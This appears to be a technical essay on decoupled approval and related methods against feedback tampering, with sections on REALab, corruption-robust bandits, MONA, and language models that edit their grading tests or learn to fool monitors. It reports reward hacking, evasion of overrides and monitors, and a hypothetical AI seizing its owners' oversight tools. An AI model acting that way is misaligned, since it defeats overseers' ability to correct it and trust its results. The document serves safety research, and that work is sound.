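Moving a register's base block adds the same amount to every later reading, whatever the question. A true answer that is 1 point higher still produces a reading 1 point higher, so the move cannot stretch or reverse the scale.

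An agent that holds or knocks the offset block may overwrite the current answer or distort it in a way that depends on the question, but these effects end when the feedback provider next writes to the register. Therefore, no self-aggrandizing action can have a lasting effect on a two-block register.

The agents in these experiments also had no way to persuade their approver, a fixed network that scored motor commands, but they could influence its input. The approver received the agent's camera image, which can misrepresent the world depending on where the agent looks. If the camera faces a wall, the approver may misjudge a step toward an apple behind the agent. This error depends on the question, but a myopic agent gets no credit for having turned toward the wall one step earlier.

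DA-PG's 6% tampering rate on Unlock Door is therefore good evidence about shifted feedback, weak evidence about brief disturbances that depend on the question, and no evidence about lasting self-promotion or persuasion. A small extension of REALab could test lasting self-promotion by giving every action its own feedback register, so that moving one register's base block would raise the scores for that action alone.

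### Bounding the total corruption

Some later theory replaces assumptions about the form of the corruption with a limit on its total amount. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses among $K$ actions, each described by $d$ numbers, while an adversary alters the rewards it observes. Over $T$ rounds, the adversary can change them by at most $C$ in total. Apart from logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret is at most proportional to

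$$\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC$$

and no algorithm can improve on the $dC$ term by more than such factors. The corruption can depend on the action in any way, so self-aggrandizing actions are allowed. But if an agent keeps tampering on a fixed share of steps, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the guarantee becomes empty.

This supports the intuition that rare tampering does limited damage, but only by analogy. Di and Gu's adversary is separate from the learner and has a fixed budget that the learner knows. A tampering agent has no fixed budget, because the corruption grows as it tampers more. Their learner also has no query separate from the action it takes.

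The amount of corruption is a poor guide to the harm it does under decoupled approval, too. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) distinguishes a strong measure, which counts only the corruption of the answer the learner receives, from a weak measure, which counts the largest corruption that any possible answer would have suffered. If an agent tampers in 5% of 1,000 steps, a uniform offset of 10 points totals 500 on both measures. A self-aggrandizing bonus of 10 points totals 500 on the weak measure but 25 on the strong one. Yet only the bonus changes the expected update, because the uniform offset cancels out.

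Di and Gu also describe how an adversary that sees the learner's action first can exploit importance sampling. It waits until the learner draws a rare action, then corrupts the feedback. The corruption counts for more because the algorithm divides by the action's small probability. DA-QL likewise divides by the query's probability, so an agent that could choose which action to take after seeing its query would have the same opportunity. This is another reason to draw the action and the query independently.

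Their paper mentions a simple precaution that also helps here. If honest rewards are known to lie within a certain range, the learner can clip observed rewards to that range, which limits the damage from any one corruption. In the two-action example, honest approval lies between 0 and 1. Clipping the feedback to that range changes the advantage against a self-aggrandizing action from $1-10p$ to $1-p$, which is never negative. Against a persuasive query, it changes the advantage from −9 to 0, so training no longer favors tampering but does not discourage it either.

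The example makes capping look especially effective because the two true scores are as far apart as the range permits. If they were 0.6 and 0.5, capping would raise the threshold for the self-aggrandizing action from 1% to 20%, and the persuasive query would still win. Capping also reduces the advantage when the corruption is a uniform offset. Both answers would get the same capped score after tampering, so the advantage would be multiplied by $1-p$. Without the cap, it would not change.

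## Does it help if one act of tampering is already too many?

Decoupled approval changes what an agent learns from an act of tampering, but it does not prevent the act. This is good enough when the damage is small or easy to repair. If a single act can destroy the feedback channel, the agent may never learn not to tamper.

### Where the first act comes from

Exploration is the obvious source of tampering, because an untrained agent tries actions more or less at random. In the two-action example, DA-PG starts out tampering half the time. If it follows its expected update with a step size of 0.1, it tampers about 55 times in the first thousand steps and about 70 more times in the next 999,000. (The calculations in this section are not from the papers.) An agent trained on perfectly secure approval would tamper just as often, since the expected updates are the same.

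Ordinary reinforcement learning also can't reinforce an action until the agent tries it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), language models trained on outcome rewards did not discover an action that was rare in their earlier training data, and training made it rarer still. If an agent tampers by chance, coupled approval reinforces the tampering and makes it a habit. Decoupled approval usually prevents the habit from forming, which is a big improvement if isolated acts of tampering are tolerable.

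### What the resets conceal

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah objected that the REALab experiments are episodic, so each new episode resets the registers. In many realistic cases nothing would undo the tampering, and the agent would not learn the right policy. Shah thought decoupling was probably fine when each act of tampering does little harm and it takes many acts to do a lot. His counterexample was an agent that rewrites the source code of its reward function. Declining to reinforce that action afterwards doesn't help, because the reward function has already been changed.

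The resets greatly affect how we should interpret the experimental results. If every act of tampering were irreversible, DA-PG's 6% rate on Unlock Door would more likely than not cause permanent damage within twelve episodes.

But Shah's claim that the agent won't learn the right policy depends on what the damage does to later answers. Suppose one act of tampering changes the channel for good in the two-action example, where the true scores are 1 for the intended action and 0 for tampering:

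| Lasting change | Later answers about the intended action | Later answers about tampering | Later training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to every answer | 11 | 10 | The intended action |
| Replaces every answer with 10 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Reverses the sign of every answer | −1 | 0 | Tampering |
| Adds 10 to answers about tampering only | 1 | 10 | Tampering |

A lasting constant offset is harmless to learning, because the proof for DA-PG considers one step at a time and puts no limit on how long an offset persists. It is even easier to handle than an offset that comes and goes. Once every answer is 10 points too high, an ordinary baseline removes the error completely. Formally, the agent has moved to a new set of states, and a table of Q-values would have to learn those states from scratch, but it could do so. (This protects the training. If the 10 points come from a user whom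 the assistant has permanently talked into generosity, the assistant has still manipulated its user.)

By contrast, if the signal is lost for good and every answer is a 10, the expected update is zero, so the policy stays on average where it was when the channel broke. An agent that was tampering 40% of the time can't learn to tamper less. Without a baseline, random updates will also change its policy.

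Keeping self-aggrandizing actions rare no longer helps either, because after a permanent change, no later steps give clean answers to outweigh the corrupt ones. Tampering would also have to be very rare for the agent never to do it. With a starting probability of 5% and a step size of 0.1, ninety steps of training lower the probability of tampering only to about 3.5%. By then, the chance that the agent has tampered at least once is about 98%.

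Turning off the resets in REALab would not test this, because the only lasting corruption its registers allow is a constant offset. Kumar and colleagues argue that changing the function that computes feedback is equivalent to changing its output at every step, so registers can represent a rewritten reward program. That is right in principle, but only for rewrites whose effects the register's physics can reproduce.

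### Would a reasoning agent ever try it?

Shah also replied to his own objection in 2020. He wrote that deep reinforcement learning systems learn mainly from experience, so removing the incentive to tamper only has an effect after the agent has stumbled on tampering. But a superintelligent system would do some reasoning, so if it had no incentive to tamper, it might work this out in advance and never try.

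This is plausible, but it depends on the agent's goal. Although decoupling removes the reward for tampering from the update, the total observed feedback still rises with the rate of tampering. An agent that had come to value high observed feedback would therefore conclude that it should tamper, while one that valued the supervisor's approval would not.

Training favors the second kind of agent when tampering is queried, because an agent that proposes tampering gets a low score for it. If tampering is never queried, the two agents may be indistinguishable. Shah's reply therefore assumes that the agent's goals match its training incentives, which decoupled approval does not guarantee.

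### Refusing an action before it happens

A more direct safeguard is to block the tampering itself, and Uesato and colleagues include a veto as an option in human-in-the-loop approval. Without the veto, the agent can still tamper with the feedback channel, even though the score stays safe.

A rule can sometimes block tampering that the supervisor doesn't recognize. In the mail example, a rule that blocks any action scored below 5 would block tampering, which the supervisor scores at 2 only because it is useless. The rule wouldn't block the document-tidying script with the hidden lines, which the supervisor scores at 8. Decoupling would still keep the script from earning reward for its effect on the ratings, but the first run could permanently ruin the file.

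The supervisor's time is again a problem, but if an automatic filter passed on only one action in 10,000, the supervisor could review the selected actions from a run of 100 million steps in less than three hours, at one action per second. The defense would then depend on the filter catching the tampering. There is some reason for optimism, because *REALab* suggests that tampering with large, lasting effects, such as replacing the rating system with one that always returns the maximum, may be easier to restrict in advance than subtle influence on a user's attention.

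The proof for DA-PG still holds if a system blocks or replaces an action before it is executed, as long as that decision doesn't depend on the query. Designers could also let a trusted policy choose every executed action at first, while the agent only queries for approval of actions. The agent could then learn that tampering gets low approval without ever having tampered. But it would learn this only for situations the trusted policy reaches.

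### How learning algorithms respond to being overruled

An agent that meets regular refusals might learn to get around them. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions. Their own experiments show that whether an agent learns to get around refusals depends on the learning algorithm.

In one environment, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, with a 10% chance of getting the option it didn't choose. The reward function has an exploitable flaw. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, they earn 2 and 3, respectively. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with one that ends the episode with a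 reward of −3.

Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, with the same outcome in every run:

| Algorithm | Chosen task | Behavior in simulation | Intended action in reality | Reward on the chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Exploits | −3 |
| Sarsa, updated with its own policy's actions | Real | Exploits | Exploits | −3 |
| Sarsa, updated with executed actions | Simulated | Exploits | Exploits | 1 |
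| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes the task | Exploits | 3 |

Q-learning agents always go where the supervisor checks them, because the Q-learning update assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action in the next state. Sarsa with executed actions avoids the place where overrides happen. Evolution strategies find a policy that behaves well only when the supervisor is checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that the lowest-scoring agents are preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

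Ignoring overrides can keep an algorithm from learning to resist correction, but for the same reason the algorithm may not learn to avoid damaging itself. In another environment, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then become random. The algorithms that left their off switch alone in a companion test drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch.

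Decoupled approval should behave more like Q-learning in this respect. The supervisor's score for a query is the same whether or not they blocked the executed action, and with a discount factor of zero, later overrides do not matter either. Training therefore does not reinforce getting around a refusal. It also does not penalize an action that the supervisor blocks as too risky but scores as useful, so the agent will keep proposing that action and will carry it out if the designers remove the check. As before, selecting among trained agents by the reward they collect would undo the protection.

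### Handing risky choices to an advisor

Shah pointed to *delegative reinforcement learning* as work that doesn't use episodic resets. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts from the problem of *traps*, states from which the agent can never make up its losses. Suppose that in one world, action A earns 1 point per step, while taking action B even once leads to a state that earns nothing forever. In a second world, the actions' effects are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out without risking the trap, so no algorithm does well in both.

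The usual guarantees obscure this difficulty. Some assume that there are no traps. Others are episodic, and either assume that the world resets between episodes or compare the agent's performance in each episode with what was still possible when it began, so a trap from an earlier episode no longer counts against the agent. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for broad classes of environments typically explore at random and so end up in every trap they encounter. DA-QL also explores at random. On its $M$-th visit to a state, it takes a random action with probability $1/M$, and these probabilities sum to infinity.

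Kosoy's agent can instead delegate a step to an advisor. It begins with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and what the advisor would do, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It samples a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in this state under every hypothesis still on the list.
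3. If so, it acts. If not, the advisor chooses, and the agent watches.
4. It updates its beliefs and drops hypotheses that have become very improbable.

This works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never steps into a trap, so any action the advisor would sometimes take must be safe. The advisor does not otherwise have to be very good, but must take a best long-term action with at least some small probability.

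With the right settings, the bound on the number of delegations grows like the fourth root of the planning horizon. If the horizon becomes sixteen times as long, this bound only doubles, and the bound on average regret per step halves. But both bounds also grow roughly like $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, that factor is about a billion, so the theorem guarantees little for an agent in a complicated world.

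Unlike decoupling, delegation offers protection before the first act of tampering. However, Kosoy's theorem assumes that the reward function is given and reliable, so it covers tampering only if designers model a broken feedback channel as a trap. Delegation also requires more of the person involved. A supervisor can miss the hidden lines in a script and score it the same as a clean one without harming decoupled training, but an advisor who would run that script violates the theorem's central assumption.

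### Testing before deployment

If designers can reset the training environment, they can tolerate some tampering there and concentrate on preventing it in the real world. They could then use a tampering detector to decide whether to deploy a model, as Uesato and colleagues suggest, and reject any model that tampers.

That rule would have rejected every agent on Unlock Door, including the ones with no incentive to tamper, so designers would need some way to tell harmless accidents from serious ones. Passing the test is also limited evidence when one act is too many. Even if an agent completes 5,000 independent test episodes without tampering, its true rate could be as high as 0.06% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 600 acts in a million episodes of use. This estimate assumes that the detector catches every act and that deployment resembles the test.

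### Behavior outside the training situations

Uesato and colleagues set aside exploration and generalization when they define convergence incentives. Their convergence proof applies only to the tabular case. The DA-PG equality does cover neural networks, but it describes only the average update in a state where training takes place, so it does not determine what the network will do in a state that did not occur in training.

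"Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval" explicitly leaves open whether an agent can still have tampering incentives if well-designed checks prevented all tampering during training. It suggests starting with policies that are linear in their features.

The question is hard because a policy trained only on uncorrupted feedback can still tamper, even if no update ever rewarded tampering. This can happen with a very small linear policy. Suppose an assistant learns one weight for running scripts with administrator rights. In training, such scripts are useful and the ratings file is out of reach, so honest approval raises the weight until the assistant runs them 95% of the time. After deployment, one of these scripts can overwrite the ratings file. If nothing else in the policy distinguishes the new situation, the assistant will also run that script 95% of the time.

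A more worrying possibility is a policy that itself plans toward some goal. Kumar and colleagues warn that if observed and true feedback agree closely during training but diverge later, a *learned optimizer*, a trained network that searches for good actions itself, may then behave dramatically differently. Their most extreme example is an AI that manages a company well until it can seize control of the tools its owners use to oversee it. In 2020 they considered such a system very unlike anything available, but thought a complete solution to tampering should deal with it.

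Checks that make tampering impossible in training normally also prevent the agent from learning about it. Decoupled approval avoids this problem, an advantage that Uesato and colleagues do not develop. The agent can still query the supervisor about an action that the checks would block, and the supervisor can give that action a low score. A DA-QL agent keeps querying every available action at some minimum rate. A DA-PG agent queries only the actions its policy proposes, so if it has learned not to propose tampering while the checks are in place, it will get no further feedback on tampering.

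## Can it be used to train language-model agents?

Language models trained on programming problems sometimes learn to change the tests that grade them. Decoupled approval is meant for this kind of problem, but no one appears to have published a direct test of it on a language model. Any case for using it has to rest on related experiments and the theory.

### Models that change their own tests

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) was an early demonstration of tampering by language models. Later studies use tasks small enough for researchers to check every answer exactly.

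*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds a training environment around the game Countdown, where the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. The model receives two Python files and can edit both. One contains the problem and a blank for the answer, and the other contains a program that checks the answer. Training rewards the model whenever the check passes, while the researchers separately compute whether the answer solves the original problem. Passing the check without solving the original problem counts as reward hacking, and it always involves an edit to the check or to the problem.

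Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the check. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked when reinforcement learning began, but by the end Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96% of its answers, while Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero.

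Simple defenses worked well here. Removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, the best result of any condition. Penalizing edits to the files brought hacking below 20%, and comparing the files before and after is enough to detect those edits. Designers may not need decoupling if they can list every way to tamper.

But such a list can go out of date. After training on Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also cheated more on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. It copied expected values from the visible tests into its code, which a file comparison would not have caught. The share of its passing solutions that a monitor classed as cheating rose from 3% to 38%.

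In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got a model to tamper without any examples of cheating. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems, rewarding it with 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The model could redefine the function that ran the tests. It learned to do this in all ten runs on a hard set of problems, of which it solved about 20% before training, and in 60% of runs on an easier set, of which it solved 49%.

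Wong and colleagues then penalized answers that a monitor flagged, using either a judge model or a detector that read the model's internal activations. Most runs still ended in hacking, because the model learned to produce answers that the monitor misjudged. Simulated monitors that erred at random on 10% or 30% of answers worked at least as well, although the real monitors had been no less accurate before training. With a 10% random error rate, a hack earned 0.8 points on average ($3 + 0.5 - 0.9 \times 3$), while an honest attempt earned about 1.25.

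The judge in decoupled approval has the same problem, because training reinforces any answer that it consistently overrates. As with REALab's tampering detector, a judge's accuracy on old answers poorly predicts how accurate it will be during training.

In both studies, the model gives a single answer that contains its solution and any tampering. Training never credits an earlier step with a later reward, so it is already myopic, and setting the discount factor to zero would have no effect.

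### What myopic approval achieved

Tampering can also take several steps. MONA, a method Farquhar and colleagues presented in 2025, has been tested against this kind of tampering. It trains the agent on each action's immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer scores the action that the agent actually takes, so the approval is coupled.

In one of their two main experiments with language models, the agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for it. A fixed copy of the same model rates whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the whole problem. The agent then writes code, and most of its reward depends on how many of its own tests the code passes. It can therefore earn a high reward for bad code by writing tests that the code will pass.

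Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for two kinds of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the agent's tests with the reward for the code it writes later, while MONA credits each step only with its own reward. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more observed reward than the MONA agents but did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

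The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They think this instruction subtly affected its exploration. The comparison between the methods is still informative, but the gain may not be the same size for a model without the instruction.

In the other experiment, the loan task, the model was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. MONA agents averaged about 0.4, and ordinary agents scored higher. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, but the MONA agents' scores did not.

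Results from a third setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, were inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce stable collusion that MONA would prevent, but ordinary training never produced stable collusion.

MONA can also undo behavior an agent has already learned, at least in a small grid world with perfect approval. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues started an agent from a policy that always blocked the camera. With MONA, the agent unlearned this in about as many steps as an agent needed to learn the intended behavior from scratch. This matters for language models because their earlier training can contain the first examples of cheating, as Countdown-Code showed.

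On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, asked why a MONA agent would not write trivial tests, since they are correct and the first reward was for correctness. Lindner replied that nothing would push the agent toward them. He added that the rating model probably gave thorough tests slightly higher ratings, despite its instructions, and that the team had not tried a reward for correctness alone. Those higher ratings may explain part of the result, but they cannot explain the difference between the methods, because the ordinary agents had the same rater and still hacked the reward.

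Filan also raised an objection from a 2020 post by Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and the overseer approves of the first paragraph because they expect the finished book to sell well. If they fail to foresee that the book will be propaganda for AI, myopic training rewards the first step of a harmful long-term plan. Separating the query from the taken action would not help, because the overseer's approval is mistaken.

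### The cost of giving up long-term rewards

In principle, myopic approval need not cost any performance. If the approval reflects the value of acting as well as possible afterwards, MONA finds the best policy. If it reflects the value of letting an expert with policy $\pi$ continue, the agent chooses

$$\operatorname{argmax}_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The highest value of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is at least the expert's average, so the agent does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues use this to argue that MONA can do better than imitation.

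With real overseers, an agent trained with MONA gives up strategies whose benefits the overseers cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could still notice and patch. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. Wong and colleagues' results suggest that such cases may not be rare once the monitor's verdicts are part of the reward.

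Designers can recover some performance by letting the agent optimize over the next few steps instead of one. In Camera Dropbox, the longest safe horizon grew with the number of boxes needed to block the camera. But designers usually won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected output. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long code. Lindner argued that overseers have a better chance against one-step hacks, because an agent has far fewer ways to trick them in one step than in ten.

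Decoupling would help with only some of what remains:

| Behavior | When it pays off | Effect of myopic optimization | What decoupling would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing trivial tests, then code that passes them | Next step | Removes the incentive | Little |
| Hiding nationality in a summary for a later decision | Next step | Removes the incentive | Little |
| Overwriting a check that also grades other answers | Same step | None | The false pass no longer favors the answer that caused it |
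| Writing code that recognizes the tests | Same step | None | None; a judge has to object to the code |
| Describing an action misleadingly to the judge | Same step | None | None |

### Two continuations, one of them executed

MONA needs little change to an ordinary training program. Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and then run a normal policy-gradient update. A decoupled version would also replace the executed action in each piece with a query. (The rest of this design, including the calculations, is an extrapolation from the theory.) For an agent that writes and runs code, one step might look like this:

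1. The system saves the context $s$, which contains the task, the transcript so far and a snapshot of the files.
2. The model writes two continuations of $s$, each with its own random draws.
3. The system runs one of them, $a$, which may edit files or start programs.
4. A judge reads $s$ and the other continuation, $k$, and scores how useful it would have been. Nobody runs $k$.
5. The training algorithm uses the score to adjust the probability of $k$.

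It makes no difference to the proof that $k$ is a text. Its log-probability is a sum over its tokens,

$$\log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(k_i \mid s, k_1, \dots, k_{i-1})$$

and the expected gradient of this sum is zero, as for any other action. An offset that $a$ adds to every score therefore still cancels on average.

Choosing what counts as one step is harder. A single token is too small to judge, and its approval would hardly differ from that of other tokens. A complete solution gives the judge enough to evaluate, but it can include an edit to the check, as in Countdown-Code. One command or one file edit seems a reasonable compromise. A single command can still run a long script, so designers might need to limit the script's length or what it can access.

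Decoupling is worth adding only if an executed action can affect the scores. Suppose designers of a task like Countdown-Code replaced the check with a judge on a separate server that read each answer without running it. Editing the check would no longer change the grade, so decoupling would not help. It would help if the agent could reach the machine that stored the scores or logs, or if the judge were a user who had been talking to the agent. An agent might also break into a separate server. Wong and colleagues mention agents running on an internal OpenAI model that broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and note that some people have suggested reward hacking as an explanation.

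### When both continuations follow one plan

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. Designers might save computing time by generating the reasoning once and then branching into two continuations, but sharing the reasoning can undo the decoupling.

In the two-action example, tampering adds 10 points to every score. Suppose the model plans to tamper half the time, and both continuations follow the plan. Tampering plans are then always scored after tampering has occurred, so their scores average 10, while those of honest plans average 1. If the update also adjusts the plan's tokens, it favors tampering exactly as coupled approval would.

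Designers could avoid this by drawing the reasoning separately for each continuation, or by branching after the plan and training only on the tokens that follow. In the second case, the two continuations are independent given the plan, so the offset cancels, but the plan isn't trained and needs to be judged as a separate action. A plan from an earlier step doesn't cause this problem because it is already part of $s$.

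Common practice with language models offers some further protection. Both Khalifa and colleagues and Wong and colleagues trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the system executes one continuation and has the judge score sixteen others, and all sixteen scores arrive in the same state $s'$. The advantage of query $i$ is then

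$$A_i = \frac{(\delta_i + c_{s'}) - (\bar\delta + c_{s'})}{\sigma} = \frac{\delta_i - \bar\delta}{\sigma}$$

where $\delta_i$ is its true approval, $\bar\delta$ is the group's average, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, which a common offset does not change. The offset disappears from every update instead of only from the average. This removes the extra noise that makes decoupled approval so expensive with a single query, and it happens before any clipping. It also works when the continuations share a plan.

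If tampering replaced all sixteen scores with a 10, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that step, which is better than learning the wrong thing. But if the executed action made the judge overrate one kind of answer, comparing scores within the group would not remove the error. The executed continuation should therefore still come from a separate draw, so that it is no more similar to any one query than to the others.

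### Paying for judgments and losing test results

Running tests is cheap, but every query needs a judge. Wong and colleagues trained on 256 answers at a time for 400 steps, or 102,400 answers in total. Kaddour and colleagues reported a cost of 23 cents for an ordinary review of a code change. At that price, judging all 102,400 answers would cost about \$24,000. If an agent took thirty steps per task, the same number of attempts would require thirty times as many judgments and cost about \$700,000. Short answers and single commands should cost less to review than whole code changes, but the judge also has to read the context.

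Losing test results as a reward may matter more than the money, because a judge who can only read code is often a poor substitute. The results can still help indirectly if the agent runs the tests as one of its actions, because their output becomes part of the next context and the judge can use it to score the agent's next proposal. For example, a proposal to declare the task finished should get a low score if three tests have just failed. An agent that had edited the tests earlier could mislead the judge into favoring particular proposals, but myopic optimization prevents the earlier edit from earning credit for that error.

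A judge could also gather evidence without executing the query. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Ok, 2026), an agent predicts what an action will do, lists specific ways in which it could be wrong, and looks for evidence of each. The agent may use only what it has already observed and actions that change nothing, such as looking up a record. It carries out the action only if it confirms none of the suspected faults. On difficult tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the method's success rate was 14.9 percentage points higher than that of the strongest alternative with the model's thinking mode on, and 25.2 points higher with it off.

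In that work, the agent checks its own actions before carrying them out, and the checks do not serve as a training signal. A judge could check a query the same way, ideally in the saved snapshot. Otherwise, the executed continuation might already have changed the files the judge inspects.

Countdown-Code would suit a first experiment because the true score of any answer is easy to compute. Researchers could execute one answer, leave its edited files in place, and use those files to grade separately sampled answers (the queries), ignoring any edits in the queries. This would test decoupling without depending on the quality of a judge.

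The hacks that Khalifa and colleagues observed would make this a demanding test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always overwrote the check so that it passed everything. Every query would then get the same score, which would weaken the training signal but not favor tampering. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed the target number to one it could reach. If that edit stayed in place, the check would fail correct answers to the original problem and pass wrong answers that reached the new target. If the model tended to give the same wrong answer, the edit would reinforce that answer, and decoupling might not be enough.

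### When the model is its own judge

Designers could avoid a separate judge by using *self-rewarding* training, in which a single network writes answers, rates them, and trains on its ratings. The policy can then affect the feedback without altering a file or server or influencing a person, because every update to the policy also updates the rater.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B for three rounds on safety questions, with GPT-5 as the reference judge. When the model trained on its own ratings, the quality of its answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. When the researchers flipped enough of the ratings to lower the initial agreement with GPT-5 from 84.8% to 72.1%, quality fell by 13.3 points over the three rounds.

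Wrong ratings would do some harm under any judge, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. The first update was the same in both versions. After that, quality fell by a further 12.8 points when the judge changed along with the policy, but by only 0.1 points when it was frozen. When enough ratings were flipped to bring initial agreement down to 17.0%, the further loss was 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 points with the frozen one.

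Their explanation concerns the direction of the updates. Let $L_J(\theta)$ measure how badly the network judges, and let $g$ be the gradient used to train its answers. After one small step of size $\eta$,

$$L_J(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_J(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla L_J(\theta) \cdot g$$

If $\nabla L_J \cdot g$ is positive, learning to answer better also makes the network a better judge, which helps explain why self-rewarding training can work. If wrong ratings turn the product negative, the update makes the network a worse judge, and its next ratings may be worse still. Zhu and colleagues prove this for a single update and leave a full theory of the collapse to future work.

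When the policy and the judge share a network, drawing the query separately can still keep the executed action from biasing the current update, but it cannot keep that update from changing later judgments. The proof for DA-PG treats the approval $\delta(s,k)$ as independent of the policy's parameters, but here it becomes $\delta_\theta(s,k)$ and shifts with every update. The update does not specifically reward answers for making the judge more lenient, because the algorithm treats each score as a fixed number. The judge changes as a side effect, and any new bias toward particular answers then enters the training signal.

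To limit the damage, Zhu and colleagues propose finding the directions in parameter space that most directly affect the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers, and removing half of each update's component along them. In a stress test that altered only the training prompts, the quality of Llama-3.2-3B's answers fell from 88.6% to 66.6% with this method and to 32.1% without it.

Decoupled approval assumes that policy updates don't change the approval, so a judge with its own parameters suits it better than one that shares the policy's. Designers could retrain this judge between rounds on new human judgments, provided that the policy has not influenced the people who give them. A frozen copy of the policy could also serve as the judge, but it would never improve, and the policy could exploit its fixed weaknesses.
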